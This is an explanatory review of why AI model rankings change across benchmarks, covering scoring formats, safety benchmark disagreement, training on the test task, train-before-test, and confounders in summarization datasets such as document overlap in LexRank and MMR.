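*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found better agreement on some subjects than on others. The researchers tested 53 models from 31 families, including commercial models and open ones with up to 685 billion parameters. All had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. The researchers collected 56 benchmarks and grouped them by what their developers said they measured. Of these, 17 covered four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven aspects of safety, such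 as bias and privacy. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because the answer format distorted the scores.

Model rankings were consistently similar across the capability benchmarks, except for summarization. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched those on a knowledge benchmark as closely as those on another reasoning benchmark. Summarization rankings differed from those for other capabilities, so a model's overall ranking may be a poorer guide to the quality of its summaries than to its performance on other tests.

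Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they had the same stated purpose. Many correlations were close to zero or negative among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content. Desai and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad. Bias, for example, can take many forms, and a model may show one form and not another.

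The scoring method also mattered. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the researchers used a regression to predict how well two benchmarks would agree. The coefficient for a shared answer format (multiple choice, short answers matched exactly, or free answers rated by a language-model judge) was 0.275, twice the 0.138 for a shared subject. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a judge and those without, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers.

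Some benchmarks may also measure something other than what their names suggest. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias, but this accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In some BBQ questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is that it can't be determined. A model that picks a stereotyped answer to one of these questions may be biased or may have reasoned badly.

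### Different scoring, same answers

The comparison of 56 benchmarks can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the scoring, because each benchmark has its own questions and its own scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) pairs each set of prompts from five safety benchmarks with each of their five scoring methods, giving 25 combinations. All five benchmarks draw their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies, so one might expect them to measure much the same thing. Every model answered each prompt once, and all five methods scored that answer.

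All 13 models were open. Four were standard instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Three were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and six were popular adaptations, some for finance or medicine.

On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the dataset's own scoring method labelled 97% of answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method, which looks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions method left almost no differences to rank, much as bAbI had, so the researchers excluded it from the rankings.

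With the other four methods, the models at the extremes barely changed rank. Gemma was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The models in between moved most. One finance model's rank varied over nine positions, and another finance model and a medical model each varied over six. Models with similar scores swap ranks easily. But when only the scoring method changed, the prompts and answers were identical, so chance differences in sampling can't explain those swaps.

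Changing the scoring method altered a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099. But this was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. The average Spearman's ρ between rankings from different benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for hate and harassment, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The scoring methods differed most on borderline answers, such as one that explains how a data breach exposes private information but gives no usable instructions. Some methods counted any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others counted only step-by-step help.

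### From benchmarks to related tasks

Users mostly want to know whether a benchmark predicts performance on their own task. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 open models (1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families) on four well-known commonsense benchmarks. They compared the resulting rankings with those on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or what an indirect request means.

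The four benchmarks agreed closely with one another. Their average ρ was about 0.92, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.75 if scores are roughly normally distributed. Agreement with the eight tasks was much worse. Between a benchmark and a task, models moved by six places on average. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the expected move is

(n² − 1) / (3n)

places, or 7.7 for 23 models. An average move of six is only a little better than that.

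The average hides large differences between tasks. WinoGrande, in which models identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, correlated with the false-belief task at ρ = 0.88. The benchmarks also predicted performance on TRIP, in which models judge whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. They were little help in predicting how well models from unseen families would recognize emotions or sarcasm.

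Small test sets probably account for some of the failures. The emotion task had only 31 examples, so a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of about ±18 points. But on one of the two metrics, several benchmarks had significant negative correlations with a task on implied meaning. Models that did better on common sense, for example, tended to do worse on that task. Small samples alone don't readily explain this, because random error pulls correlations towards zero.

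Cleaning up the benchmarks didn't make their rankings agree more. Gevers and Daelemans also tested a revised version of each benchmark, in which other researchers had removed flawed questions or reworded them. Three of the four revisions largely preserved the original ranking. The fourth, a paraphrase of WinoGrande called WinoWhat, changed the ranking, but its ρ with the false-belief task was 0.35, down from 0.88 for the original.

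### Practice on the test task

A model may rank low on a benchmark because it lacks the ability or because it has never practised that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that differences in how much models have practised explain much of why some appear better than others. The paper distinguishes such practice from contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has an advantage over one trained mostly on ordinary web pages, even if neither has seen the test.

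One study compared 56 base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It used MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which tests multi-step mathematical reasoning. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to their training data.

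The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

This result could have another explanation, such as extra training that happened to suit the older models. Two further experiments strengthen the case that practice plays a role. In one, the researchers used only older models and compared them with copies that had received the extra training. The copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models, but it disappeared once both groups were trained further.

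The other experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice benchmarks, but evaluators usually score them by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. They had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the lead vanished when the researchers stopped listing the options.

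Contamination doesn't explain this pattern well. If newer models had mainly memorized test questions, their lead shouldn't depend so much on how the options appear. Contamination may still have raised the scores of particular models.

Giving every model the same extra training also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with largest moves of 21 and 16 places respectively. Two unrelated rankings of 56 models would differ by an average of 18.7 places, so the original rankings contained real information, but unequal practice had distorted them considerably. Scores still rose steadily with the computation used to build the models, so the extra training had not made them all equal.

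### Train-before-test

Zhang and colleagues turned this correction into a general method, train-before-test, and applied it to their 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They tried three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This produced 1,464 trained models.

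The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of system pairs that changed order fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, and NQ-Open's average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The base models' order was evidently present before the added training, which suggests that the training did not create this agreement by making all the models alike. Zhang and colleagues checked the base models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on documents from 2025 that none of them could have seen. Perplexity before the added training ranked the base models much as their benchmark scores did afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the corresponding figure was only 0.51.

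After equal training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. This factor rose with the computation used to build the models. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many comparisons were between a large model and a much smaller one. An average τ of 0.76 across such a range doesn't guarantee that rankings of similarly sized models would agree as well.

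The choice of benchmarks may also have helped the method. The researchers excluded six candidate benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. That is reasonable if the training didn't work, but it also removes cases in which the method might have failed to make rankings agree.

### Reinforcement learning at test time

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one math model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the source.

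Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. It has two steps:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, to learn the format of the task.
2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions many times. It receives a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often, so this step doesn't use the correct answers.

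Models trained on test questions, even without the answers, might score well only because they have adapted to those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

The rankings on GSM8K and MathQA had disagreed strongly but became much more consistent. The rankings on GSM8K and a close variant already agreed and continued to agree.

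The method also reduced the apparent gains from specialized training. In the original papers, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B given extra reasoning training beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel applied their method. The original scores came from different papers, so differences in testing conditions may account for part of the 27 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger model, kept its lead, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain every advantage.

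### What equal training leaves unexplained

About one pair of models in eight still changed order between benchmarks after Zhang and colleagues gave all the models the same training. Agreement was lowest between the mathematics benchmarks and those on physics, biology and chemistry, with an average τ of 0.66. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models had not fully adapted, since the training method updates only a small part of each model, or that the remaining changes in order are measurement noise. Real differences in what the models are good at could also explain some of these changes, but the averages aren't enough to separate such differences from chance.

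Unlike ordinary testing, train-before-test shows which model is likely to be best after further training, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to adapt one. For someone who will use a model as released, rankings still agree less across datasets, because a model that could have learned a task but hasn't will do it badly. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test. They also note that some commercial providers make it difficult to train their models further, which limits where the method can be used.

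A theoretical argument also supports equal training. Developers can climb a leaderboard by training their models on its task, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same. *Leaderboard Incentives* models this as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, training all models on the task before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. The argument is less useful if models have several distinct strengths rather than a single underlying quality.

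### Why the studies reach different answers

In the studies with the most stable rankings, the systems had mostly been prepared equally for the test. Liu, Lee and colleagues retrained every approach on every benchmark, and Salaudeen and Hardt did the same with ImageNot. Recht and colleagues didn't retrain their classifiers, but these had generally learned from the same ImageNet training set, and the new test images required the same kind of answer. Train-before-test creates similar conditions for language models, and their rankings agree more across benchmarks as a result.

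Rankings can agree without equal preparation, however. The capability rankings of Desai and colleagues agreed consistently even though each developer had trained its models differently. This may be because all 53 models were instruction-tuned and so had probably practised answering questions, while Zhang and colleagues mixed instruction-tuned models with base models. Neither study tested this explanation.

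Differences in scoring and differences in training can each reorder models without the other. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings disagreed across benchmarks until the models had equal training, even though nearly all the benchmarks used multiple choice and simple accuracy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scoring method changed the rankings while the models' training and answers stayed the same.

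Rankings of summarization systems depend both on the metric and, as in Dey and colleagues' comparison, on how well each system's training matches the test. The experiments that equalized training used question answering, classification and mathematics, so it is unclear how many of the ranking reversals between summarization datasets would remain if training were equalized there too.

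## What would show that a dataset property causes a reversal

Researchers often explain a reversal by pointing to a property of the datasets. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Two datasets differ in property P.
2. Systems rank differently on them.
3. P favours some of the systems.
4. Therefore the difference in P caused the change in ranking.

Dey and colleagues write that LexRank performs well when the source documents overlap a lot, as in Opinosis. By their measure, Opinosis has more overlap than DUC, and LexRank ranks first on Opinosis and fourth on DUC. The explanation is plausible, because LexRank picks sentences that resemble many others. But Multi-News has by far the most overlap of the five datasets, and LexRank ranks seventh out of eight on it.

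The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, because datasets differ in many ways at once. A difference that accompanies P and independently affects the ranking is a confounder. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) attributes unexpected reversals between language models to unmeasured confounders. On a benchmark for following formatting instructions, one model can beat another on difficult questions and lose to it on easy ones. If two datasets differed in both topic and difficulty, someone who looked only at topic could mistake it for the cause of a reversal that was due to difficulty.

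Training can be a confounder too: LexRank may have come first on Opinosis because its neural rivals had learned from news articles.

### Five datasets with many differences

The table lists both properties that Dey and colleagues measured and facts about how people built and used the datasets. An overlap score closer to zero means more overlap. Compression is high when the reference is short compared with its sources.

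| Dataset | Overlap | New words in references | Compression | References per topic | Neural systems trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC | −6.60 | 11.5% | 57 | 4 | No |
| TAC | −4.43 | 9.9% | 55 | 4 | No |
| Opinosis | −5.53 | 11.5% | not reported | about 4 | No |
| Multi-News | −1.03 | 32.3% | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| CQASumm | −9.16 | 41.4% | 6 | 1 | Yes |

The neural systems did best on Multi-News and CQASumm, the only two datasets for which they had suitable training. These two also have more new wording in their references, fewer references per topic and, going by the available figures, much lower compression. Any of these differences could explain the neural systems' success, and results from the five datasets can't separate their effects. Separating them would require, for instance, testing the systems on a dataset that has heavily reworded references but that they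 had not trained on.

With so few datasets, a property can also easily fit by accident. A property that orders five datasets at random has a one-in-five chance of putting Multi-News and CQASumm in the top two or bottom two places. With ten unrelated properties like this, the chance that at least one does so is 89%.

Dey and colleagues also correlate the properties with each other. They report a correlation of 0.83 between overlap and the Pyramid score, which measures how well a reference covers the facts that recur most across the sources. They also report a correlation of −0.85 between overlap and redundancy, or repetition of content. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which with five data points requires a correlation above about 0.88 in size. The redundancy and overlap values they print give a correlation of −0.71, not −0.85, and removing Multi-News changes it to +0.42.

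Even a reliable correlation here would show only that the two properties tend to occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate. It would not link either property to a ranking. Dey and colleagues leave a causal analysis to future work.

### Changing one property

The most direct test is to change the property in a dataset, keep everything else the same, and rank the systems again. In summarization, researchers can shuffle the source documents, rewrite the references or correct wrong labels.

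Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, found that models built from decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time, beat neural networks on a benchmark of 45 tabular datasets. They then randomly rotated the numerical datasets, which replaces each column with a mixture of all the columns. A rotation can be undone, so it loses no information, but a column no longer stands for a single thing such as age or weight. After the rotation, the neural networks beat the tree-based models. The examples and labels were the same, so mixing the columns must have caused the reversal.

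But nobody uses rotated tables in practice. An experiment like this shows that a property can reverse a ranking, but not that it caused a reversal between two particular datasets, because those datasets may differ too little in that property.

An edit may also change more than the researchers intend. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed uninformative columns, the gap between simple neural networks and the other models narrowed, but they note that they also removed some informative and redundant columns. Similarly, shortening a reference usually changes its wording.

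When changing one dataset property also changes another, it sometimes helps to measure the effect of the second change. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) examines methods that predict which genes regulate which others. Changing only the set of candidate gene pairs reversed the order of 22 of 135 pairs of methods (16%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 23%). This can also change the proportion of true regulatory pairs in the set, which could itself affect the scores. The paper therefore splits the change in each lead into a part due to that proportion and a part due to how well the methods tell true pairs from false ones. The part due to the proportion did not reduce the original leader's lead in any of the reversals, so the proportion can't have caused them.

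If a benchmark averages several tests, researchers can remove the suspect ones and recompute the ranking. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared a safety leaderboard with a ranking on newly generated harmful prompts and found a Kendall's τ of −0.02. The leaderboard averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and two that check their output for harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67.

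Deniz and colleagues argue that mixing different kinds of test causes the same problem on other safety leaderboards. Results from a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, don't support this explanation. Keeping only the refusal tests there lowered τ from 0.60 to 0.51, although the comparison covers only ten models, so the drop may be due to chance.

### Comparing parts of one dataset

Researchers can also sort the inputs of one dataset by P and compare the rankings on the resulting subsets. This keeps the trained systems and the metric the same. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, did this with 125 models on SQuAD and 10 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. For each of six properties, they sorted the test set from lowest to highest value and split it into ten equal parts. They also ranked the models on 200 random subsets of the same size to see how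 much rankings vary by chance.

The table shows how many of the ten rankings differed significantly from the overall one. Chance alone would give about 0.5.

| Property | SQuAD | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among annotators | 9 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 7 | 7 |
| How well an input separates strong models from weak ones | 7 | 4 |
| Inconsistent model predictions during training | 3 | 0 |
| Text length | 2 | 0 |
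| Unlikely wording | 1 | 0 |

Kovatchev and Lease suspect that rankings were more stable on MNLI because they tested fewer models on it. They found no correlation among the six properties, which removes some confounding, but the subsets may still differ in an unmeasured property, such as topic.

The random subsets also don't account for differences in how widely scores are spread. If nearly every model answers the easiest tenth of the questions correctly, the order of the models on that tenth is mostly due to chance, as it was on the bAbI tasks.

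The same approach works for the mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew test sets of 1,000 questions using four sampling methods that gave different mixes of subjects. Changing the mix altered the models' ranks and reversed the order of some pairs.

### Comparing many datasets

With enough datasets, researchers can relate the gap between two systems to the properties of each dataset. More datasets let them detect weaker associations. With five datasets, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 51 it need only exceed 0.28, and with 1,815 only 0.05.

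*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev et al., 2026) tested hundreds of properties on 51 tabular datasets. About one in twenty unrelated properties would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the study corrected for the number of tests. Only two associations remained significant, and neither concerned how neural networks compare with tree-based models.

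One of the two involved the pretrained models TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6. TabICLv2 did relatively better when a table's columns were easier to predict from one another. The researchers used this property alone to predict the winner on datasets left out of the calculation, and were right 76% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more frequent winner. The 76% is probably too high, because they had used all 51 datasets to choose the property.

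They then ran an experiment on artificial data. When they added columns of random noise to a task with three informative columns, TabICLv2 fell well behind. When they kept the number of columns the same but made the noise columns near-copies of one another, most of the gap closed. The regression and the experiment together make a much stronger case than either would alone, because the regression linked the property to the gap on real datasets and the experiment showed that changing the property changes the gap.

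Larger collections of datasets have produced more associations. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks, tree-based models and the pretrained model TabPFN on 1,815 datasets, and each type won on about a third of them. The datasets on which neural networks won had 8,260 rows on average, and 57% of their columns held categories instead of numbers. Where tree-based models won, the figures were 6,144 rows and 44%. Both differences were highly significant.

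Jiang and colleagues' larger sample may explain why they found associations that Herre and colleagues did not. But Jiang and colleagues ran the models with default settings, while Herre and colleagues used results from tuned models on hand-picked datasets. This could matter because *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2023) had also linked the models' relative performance to dataset properties, and Herre and colleagues cite later work in which such links disappeared under better testing. Jiang and colleagues also examined one property at a time, so they could have mistaken an effect of the categorical columns for an effect of the number of rows.

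Summarization researchers don't have hundreds of datasets to compare. They could build synthetic ones and vary a single property, but rankings on artificial data may not carry over to real data. For example, the question-answering benchmark made of random words did not reproduce the full ranking on SQuAD. The type of artificial data can also matter. *CausalArena* (2026) tests methods for working out which variables cause which, and their order changes between its synthetic, semantic and formula-based data.

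### Translated and native benchmarks

A recent comparison of translated and native benchmarks rules out several confounders but leaves one. Developers often test language models in languages other than English with a translation of the English benchmark MMLU. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ranks models the same way as a benchmark written in the language itself. The study compared 29 models' rankings on machine-translated MMLU and on native benchmarks in five languages.

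Strong models tend to do well on every benchmark, so two rankings can agree even if the benchmarks have little else in common. The researchers therefore first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then added its translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation in native scores this explained.

| Native benchmark | Language | τ with translated MMLU | Extra variation explained |
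|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and professional exams) | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8% |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4% |
| INCLUDE (exams) | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| NRK-Quiz (broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence exams) | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| INCLUDE (exams) | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% |
| SwedishFacts (facts about Sweden) | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5%, not significant |

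The two Swedish benchmarks make the most informative comparison. The models, language and translated test are the same for both, yet τ is 0.89 for Skolprov and only 0.51 for SwedishFacts. This means that about 5% of model pairs change order for Skolprov and about 25% for SwedishFacts. Neither the language nor the translation quality can explain this difference, so it must come from the native benchmarks.

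Thellmann and colleagues think the main reason is local content. They estimate that 98% of the questions in SwedishFacts depend on cultural or regional knowledge, compared with 14% in Skolprov. But SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven benchmarks with open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

The Danish test gives some reason to suspect the format. It is multiple-choice, and its τ is 0.82 even though about 95% of its questions depend on local knowledge. Desai and colleagues also found that a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. But the translated score added very little to the prediction for the Danish test, which Thellmann and colleagues take as evidence that local content matters even in multiple-choice tests. Running a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts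 on the same 29 models would help settle the question.

### Three tests for a proposed cause

A claim that property P caused a reversal should pass three tests:

1. The reversal occurs between systems that P should favour and systems that it should not. Researchers should make this prediction before they see the rankings, since it is easy to find a reason afterwards why P suited the winner.
2. The reversal is too large for sampling error to explain.
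3. The reversal shrinks when researchers change P and nothing else.

The third test can also show how much of a reversal P explains. Let L₁ and L₂ be system A's lead over system B on the two datasets, and let L₁* be its lead on the first dataset after researchers have given P the value it has in the second. Then

share due to P = (L₁ − L₁*) / (L₁ − L₂)

ICSISumm led CopyTransformer by 8.77 points on DUC and trailed by 6.37 on Multi-News, a swing of 15.14 points. Suppose researchers changed the overlap between DUC's source documents to match Multi-News, and the lead fell to 5.77. Overlap would then account for 3 points, or about 20% of the swing. It would have to account for more than 8.77 points, or about 58%, to reverse the order on its own.

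The share can depend on which dataset the researchers edit, because one property may matter only together with another. For example, overlap might make little difference with short sources but a lot with long ones. Making the opposite change in the second dataset is therefore worthwhile too.

For neural systems, the share can also depend on whether researchers change only the test inputs or retrain the systems on changed data as well.

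## Overlap between source documents

In news, the facts that most articles repeat are usually the ones a summary needs. Many summarization systems rely on this pattern, but it may not hold elsewhere. *Beyond Centrality and Structural Features* (Zopf, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2016) gives the example of the Panama Papers, a collection of 11.5 million emails, PDFs and other files. In such a collection, an important fact may appear only once.

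Differences in overlap between source documents could reverse a ranking. High overlap should help systems that pick sentences resembling many others, as long as they avoid picking the same fact twice. When overlap is low, these systems may pick sentences that resemble others for trivial reasons, and a system that judges importance in another way should overtake them.

### LexRank on two sets of documents

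Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, describe their 2004 method as a vote among sentences:

1. Turn each sentence into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of sentences, and link the pairs above a threshold such as 0.1. Every sentence also has a link to itself.
3. Give all sentences the same score. Then let each one divide its score equally among the sentences it links to, and repeat until the scores settle.

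The final score of sentence u satisfies

p(u) = d/N + (1 − d) × Σ p(v)/deg(v)

where the sum runs over the sentences v linked to u, deg(v) is the number of links v has, and N is the number of sentences. The small constant d, here 0.15, spreads part of the score evenly over all sentences, which guarantees a single solution. A vote from a high-scoring sentence counts for more, but a sentence with many links has to split its vote.

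The table applies this to two invented sets of three documents, each two sentences long. One set contains newspaper reports of a bridge closure, and the other contains forum answers to a question about squealing bicycle brakes. Every sentence has four words of equal weight, so the similarity of two sentences is the number of words they share divided by four.

| Document | Bridge reports | Score | Brake answers | Score |
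|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storm closes harbour bridge. | 0.21 | Clean both rims thoroughly. | 0.17 |
| 1 | Ferries cross harbour instead. | 0.12 | Mine squealed all winter. | 0.15 |
| 2 | Storm closes bridge overnight. | 0.21 | Sand down glazed pads. | 0.17 |
| 2 | Engineers inspect cables overnight. | 0.12 | Winter riding is miserable. | 0.21 |
| 3 | Storm shuts city bridge. | 0.21 | Angle each brake shoe. | 0.17 |
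| 3 | City schools stay open. | 0.12 | Riding home was embarrassing. | 0.15 |

LexRank finds the main news in the bridge reports because all three documents contain it. The brake answers have almost nothing in common, so each piece of advice links only to itself and gets exactly the average score. "Winter riding is miserable" ranks highest because it shares "winter" with one sentence and "riding" with another.

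In the bridge reports, the three highest-scoring sentences all report the closure, so a two-sentence summary made from them would repeat itself. Erkan and Radev therefore added a separate step that penalizes sentences similar to those already chosen. Two programs called LexRank can differ in this step, which matters most when the documents overlap heavily.

### MMR's trade-off

Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR) builds that penalty into the choice of each sentence. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, reported its clearest benefit in summaries of several documents. At each step, the method adds the sentence with the highest value of

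λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to a sentence already chosen

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 repetition carries no penalty, and at λ = 0 only novelty counts. Carbonell and Goldstein measured relevance by similarity to a user's query. A general summary has no query, so for the bridge reports let relevance be the LexRank score divided by the highest LexRank score. That gives 1 for each closure sentence and 0.575 for the others.

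Suppose MMR has already selected "Storm closes harbour bridge". With λ = 0.5, "Storm shuts city bridge" scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. "Engineers inspect cables overnight" shares no words with the selected sentence and scores 0.5 × 0.575 = 0.29, so MMR ranks it higher, tied with the sentence about schools. With λ = 0.7, the scores are 0.55 and 0.40, so MMR selects "Storm shuts city bridge" and the summary includes the closure twice. The order switches at a λ of about 0.54. A setting that works well on documents with little overlap may therefore allow too much repetition on others.

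MMR does not help with the brake answers, because it still selects "Winter riding is miserable" first and then provides no basis for choosing among the three pieces of advice.

### When repetition no longer indicates importance

Zopf and colleagues tested the mechanism by editing DUC 2004. They shuffled the sentences, then repeatedly copied the sentence least similar to all the others into a random document, until the collection was two, five or ten times its original size. The copies added no new information, so the best possible extractive summary had a ROUGE-1 of about 40.4 at every size.

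The comparison covers three systems and two baselines. Centroid selects sentences whose words are frequent across the collection. CPSum learns from 100,000 news articles which word pairs tend to end up in a summary, and does not use repetition in the sources. The table gives ROUGE-1 recall.

| System | Original | Shuffled | Twice the size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 35.42 | 31.58 | 30.82 | 26.90 | 24.74 |
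| First sentences | 34.24 | 31.38 | 27.86 | 26.36 | 25.48 |
| CPSum | 32.67 | 32.47 | 32.64 | 32.64 | 32.64 |
| LexRank | 32.31 | 32.19 | 31.86 | 30.52 | 29.90 |
| Random sentences | 29.55 | 30.95 | 28.63 | 27.36 | 26.33 |

Centroid falls from first place to last, below random sentences. But much of the reordering came from the shuffling, which removed clues about position before the researchers copied anything. The shuffled column is therefore the fair baseline for measuring the effect of repetition.

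CPSum's lead over LexRank grew from 0.28 points to 2.74. On ROUGE-2, LexRank began 0.41 points ahead of CPSum and ended 0.95 behind. With only 50 topics, leads of less than a point could be due to chance, but on both metrics the gap shifted towards CPSum with each enlargement, as the mechanism predicts.

LexRank may have held up better than Centroid because copies of an isolated sentence link mainly to one another. LexRank gives an average score to sentences that all link to one another and to nothing else, however many there are. Centroid counts words across the whole collection, so each copy gives the sentence's unimportant words more weight. Erkan and Radev had found LexRank similarly robust when they added two unrelated documents to each group of ten.

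The copying changed whether the repeated content was important, which a measure of overlap alone can't capture. It did not reduce the overlap between documents, and may have increased it, since copies of one sentence could land in several documents.

### Measuring inter-document similarity

Dey and colleagues measure overlap with a score called inter-document similarity (IDS). They treat each document as a collection of content units, or atomic pieces of information. If P_A(ω) is the share of document A's units that are unit ω, then

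relevance(A, B) = Σ P_A(ω) log P_B(ω)

The IDS of document B is the average of this quantity over all the other documents A in the group. The logarithm of a share is never positive, so IDS is at most zero, and Dey and colleagues interpret values nearer zero as more overlap. The table compares their IDS values with LexRank's rank among the eight systems on ROUGE-1.

| Dataset | IDS | Units in two identical documents with this score | LexRank's place |
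|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | −1.03 | 3 | 7th |
| TAC | −4.43 | 84 | 3rd |
| Opinosis | −5.53 | 252 | 1st |
| DUC | −6.60 | 735 | 4th |
| CQASumm | −9.16 | about 9,500 | 2nd |

The third column exposes a flaw in the measure. The relevance formula is the sum of two familiar quantities with their signs reversed:

Σ P_A log P_B = −H(A) − KL(A‖B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, which is higher when A's content is more varied. Only KL(A‖B), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reflects overlap between the two documents. It is zero when they have the same distribution of units and grows as B's distribution departs from A's.

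Two identical documents have zero divergence, so their score depends only on entropy. If they have n equally frequent units, they score −ln n, which is −2.30 for 10 units and −6.91 for 1,000. Two identical documents with 1,000 units would therefore appear to overlap less than the average pair in DUC. Long documents with many topics tend to score low even when they repeat one another closely.

The formula also breaks down when A contains a unit that B lacks, because it then requires the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A program must either give absent units a small probability or skip them, and the formula does not specify which. Skipping them would make documents with little overlap score as more similar than identical ones. Two documents that each had ten equally frequent units but shared only one would score 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.23, which is closer to zero than the −2.30 for two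 identical documents of ten such units.

The IDS of −1.03 for Multi-News is hard to believe for full news articles. Divergence can't be negative, so the entropy averages at most 1.03, which is the entropy of a document with about three equally frequent units, or about 11 with base-10 logarithms. Either the units are very coarse or the program didn't apply the formula to complete articles. The claim that Multi-News has the most overlap should be checked with another measure, such as the average cosine similarity between documents.

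### LexRank on Opinosis

LexRank's seventh place on Multi-News counts against the idea that high overlap explains its success on Opinosis. The other IDS values don't support it either, since Opinosis is only in the middle and LexRank came second on CQASumm, which has the lowest IDS. Across the five datasets, LexRank tends to place worse where overlap is higher (Spearman's ρ = −0.5), although five datasets are too few for this to mean much.

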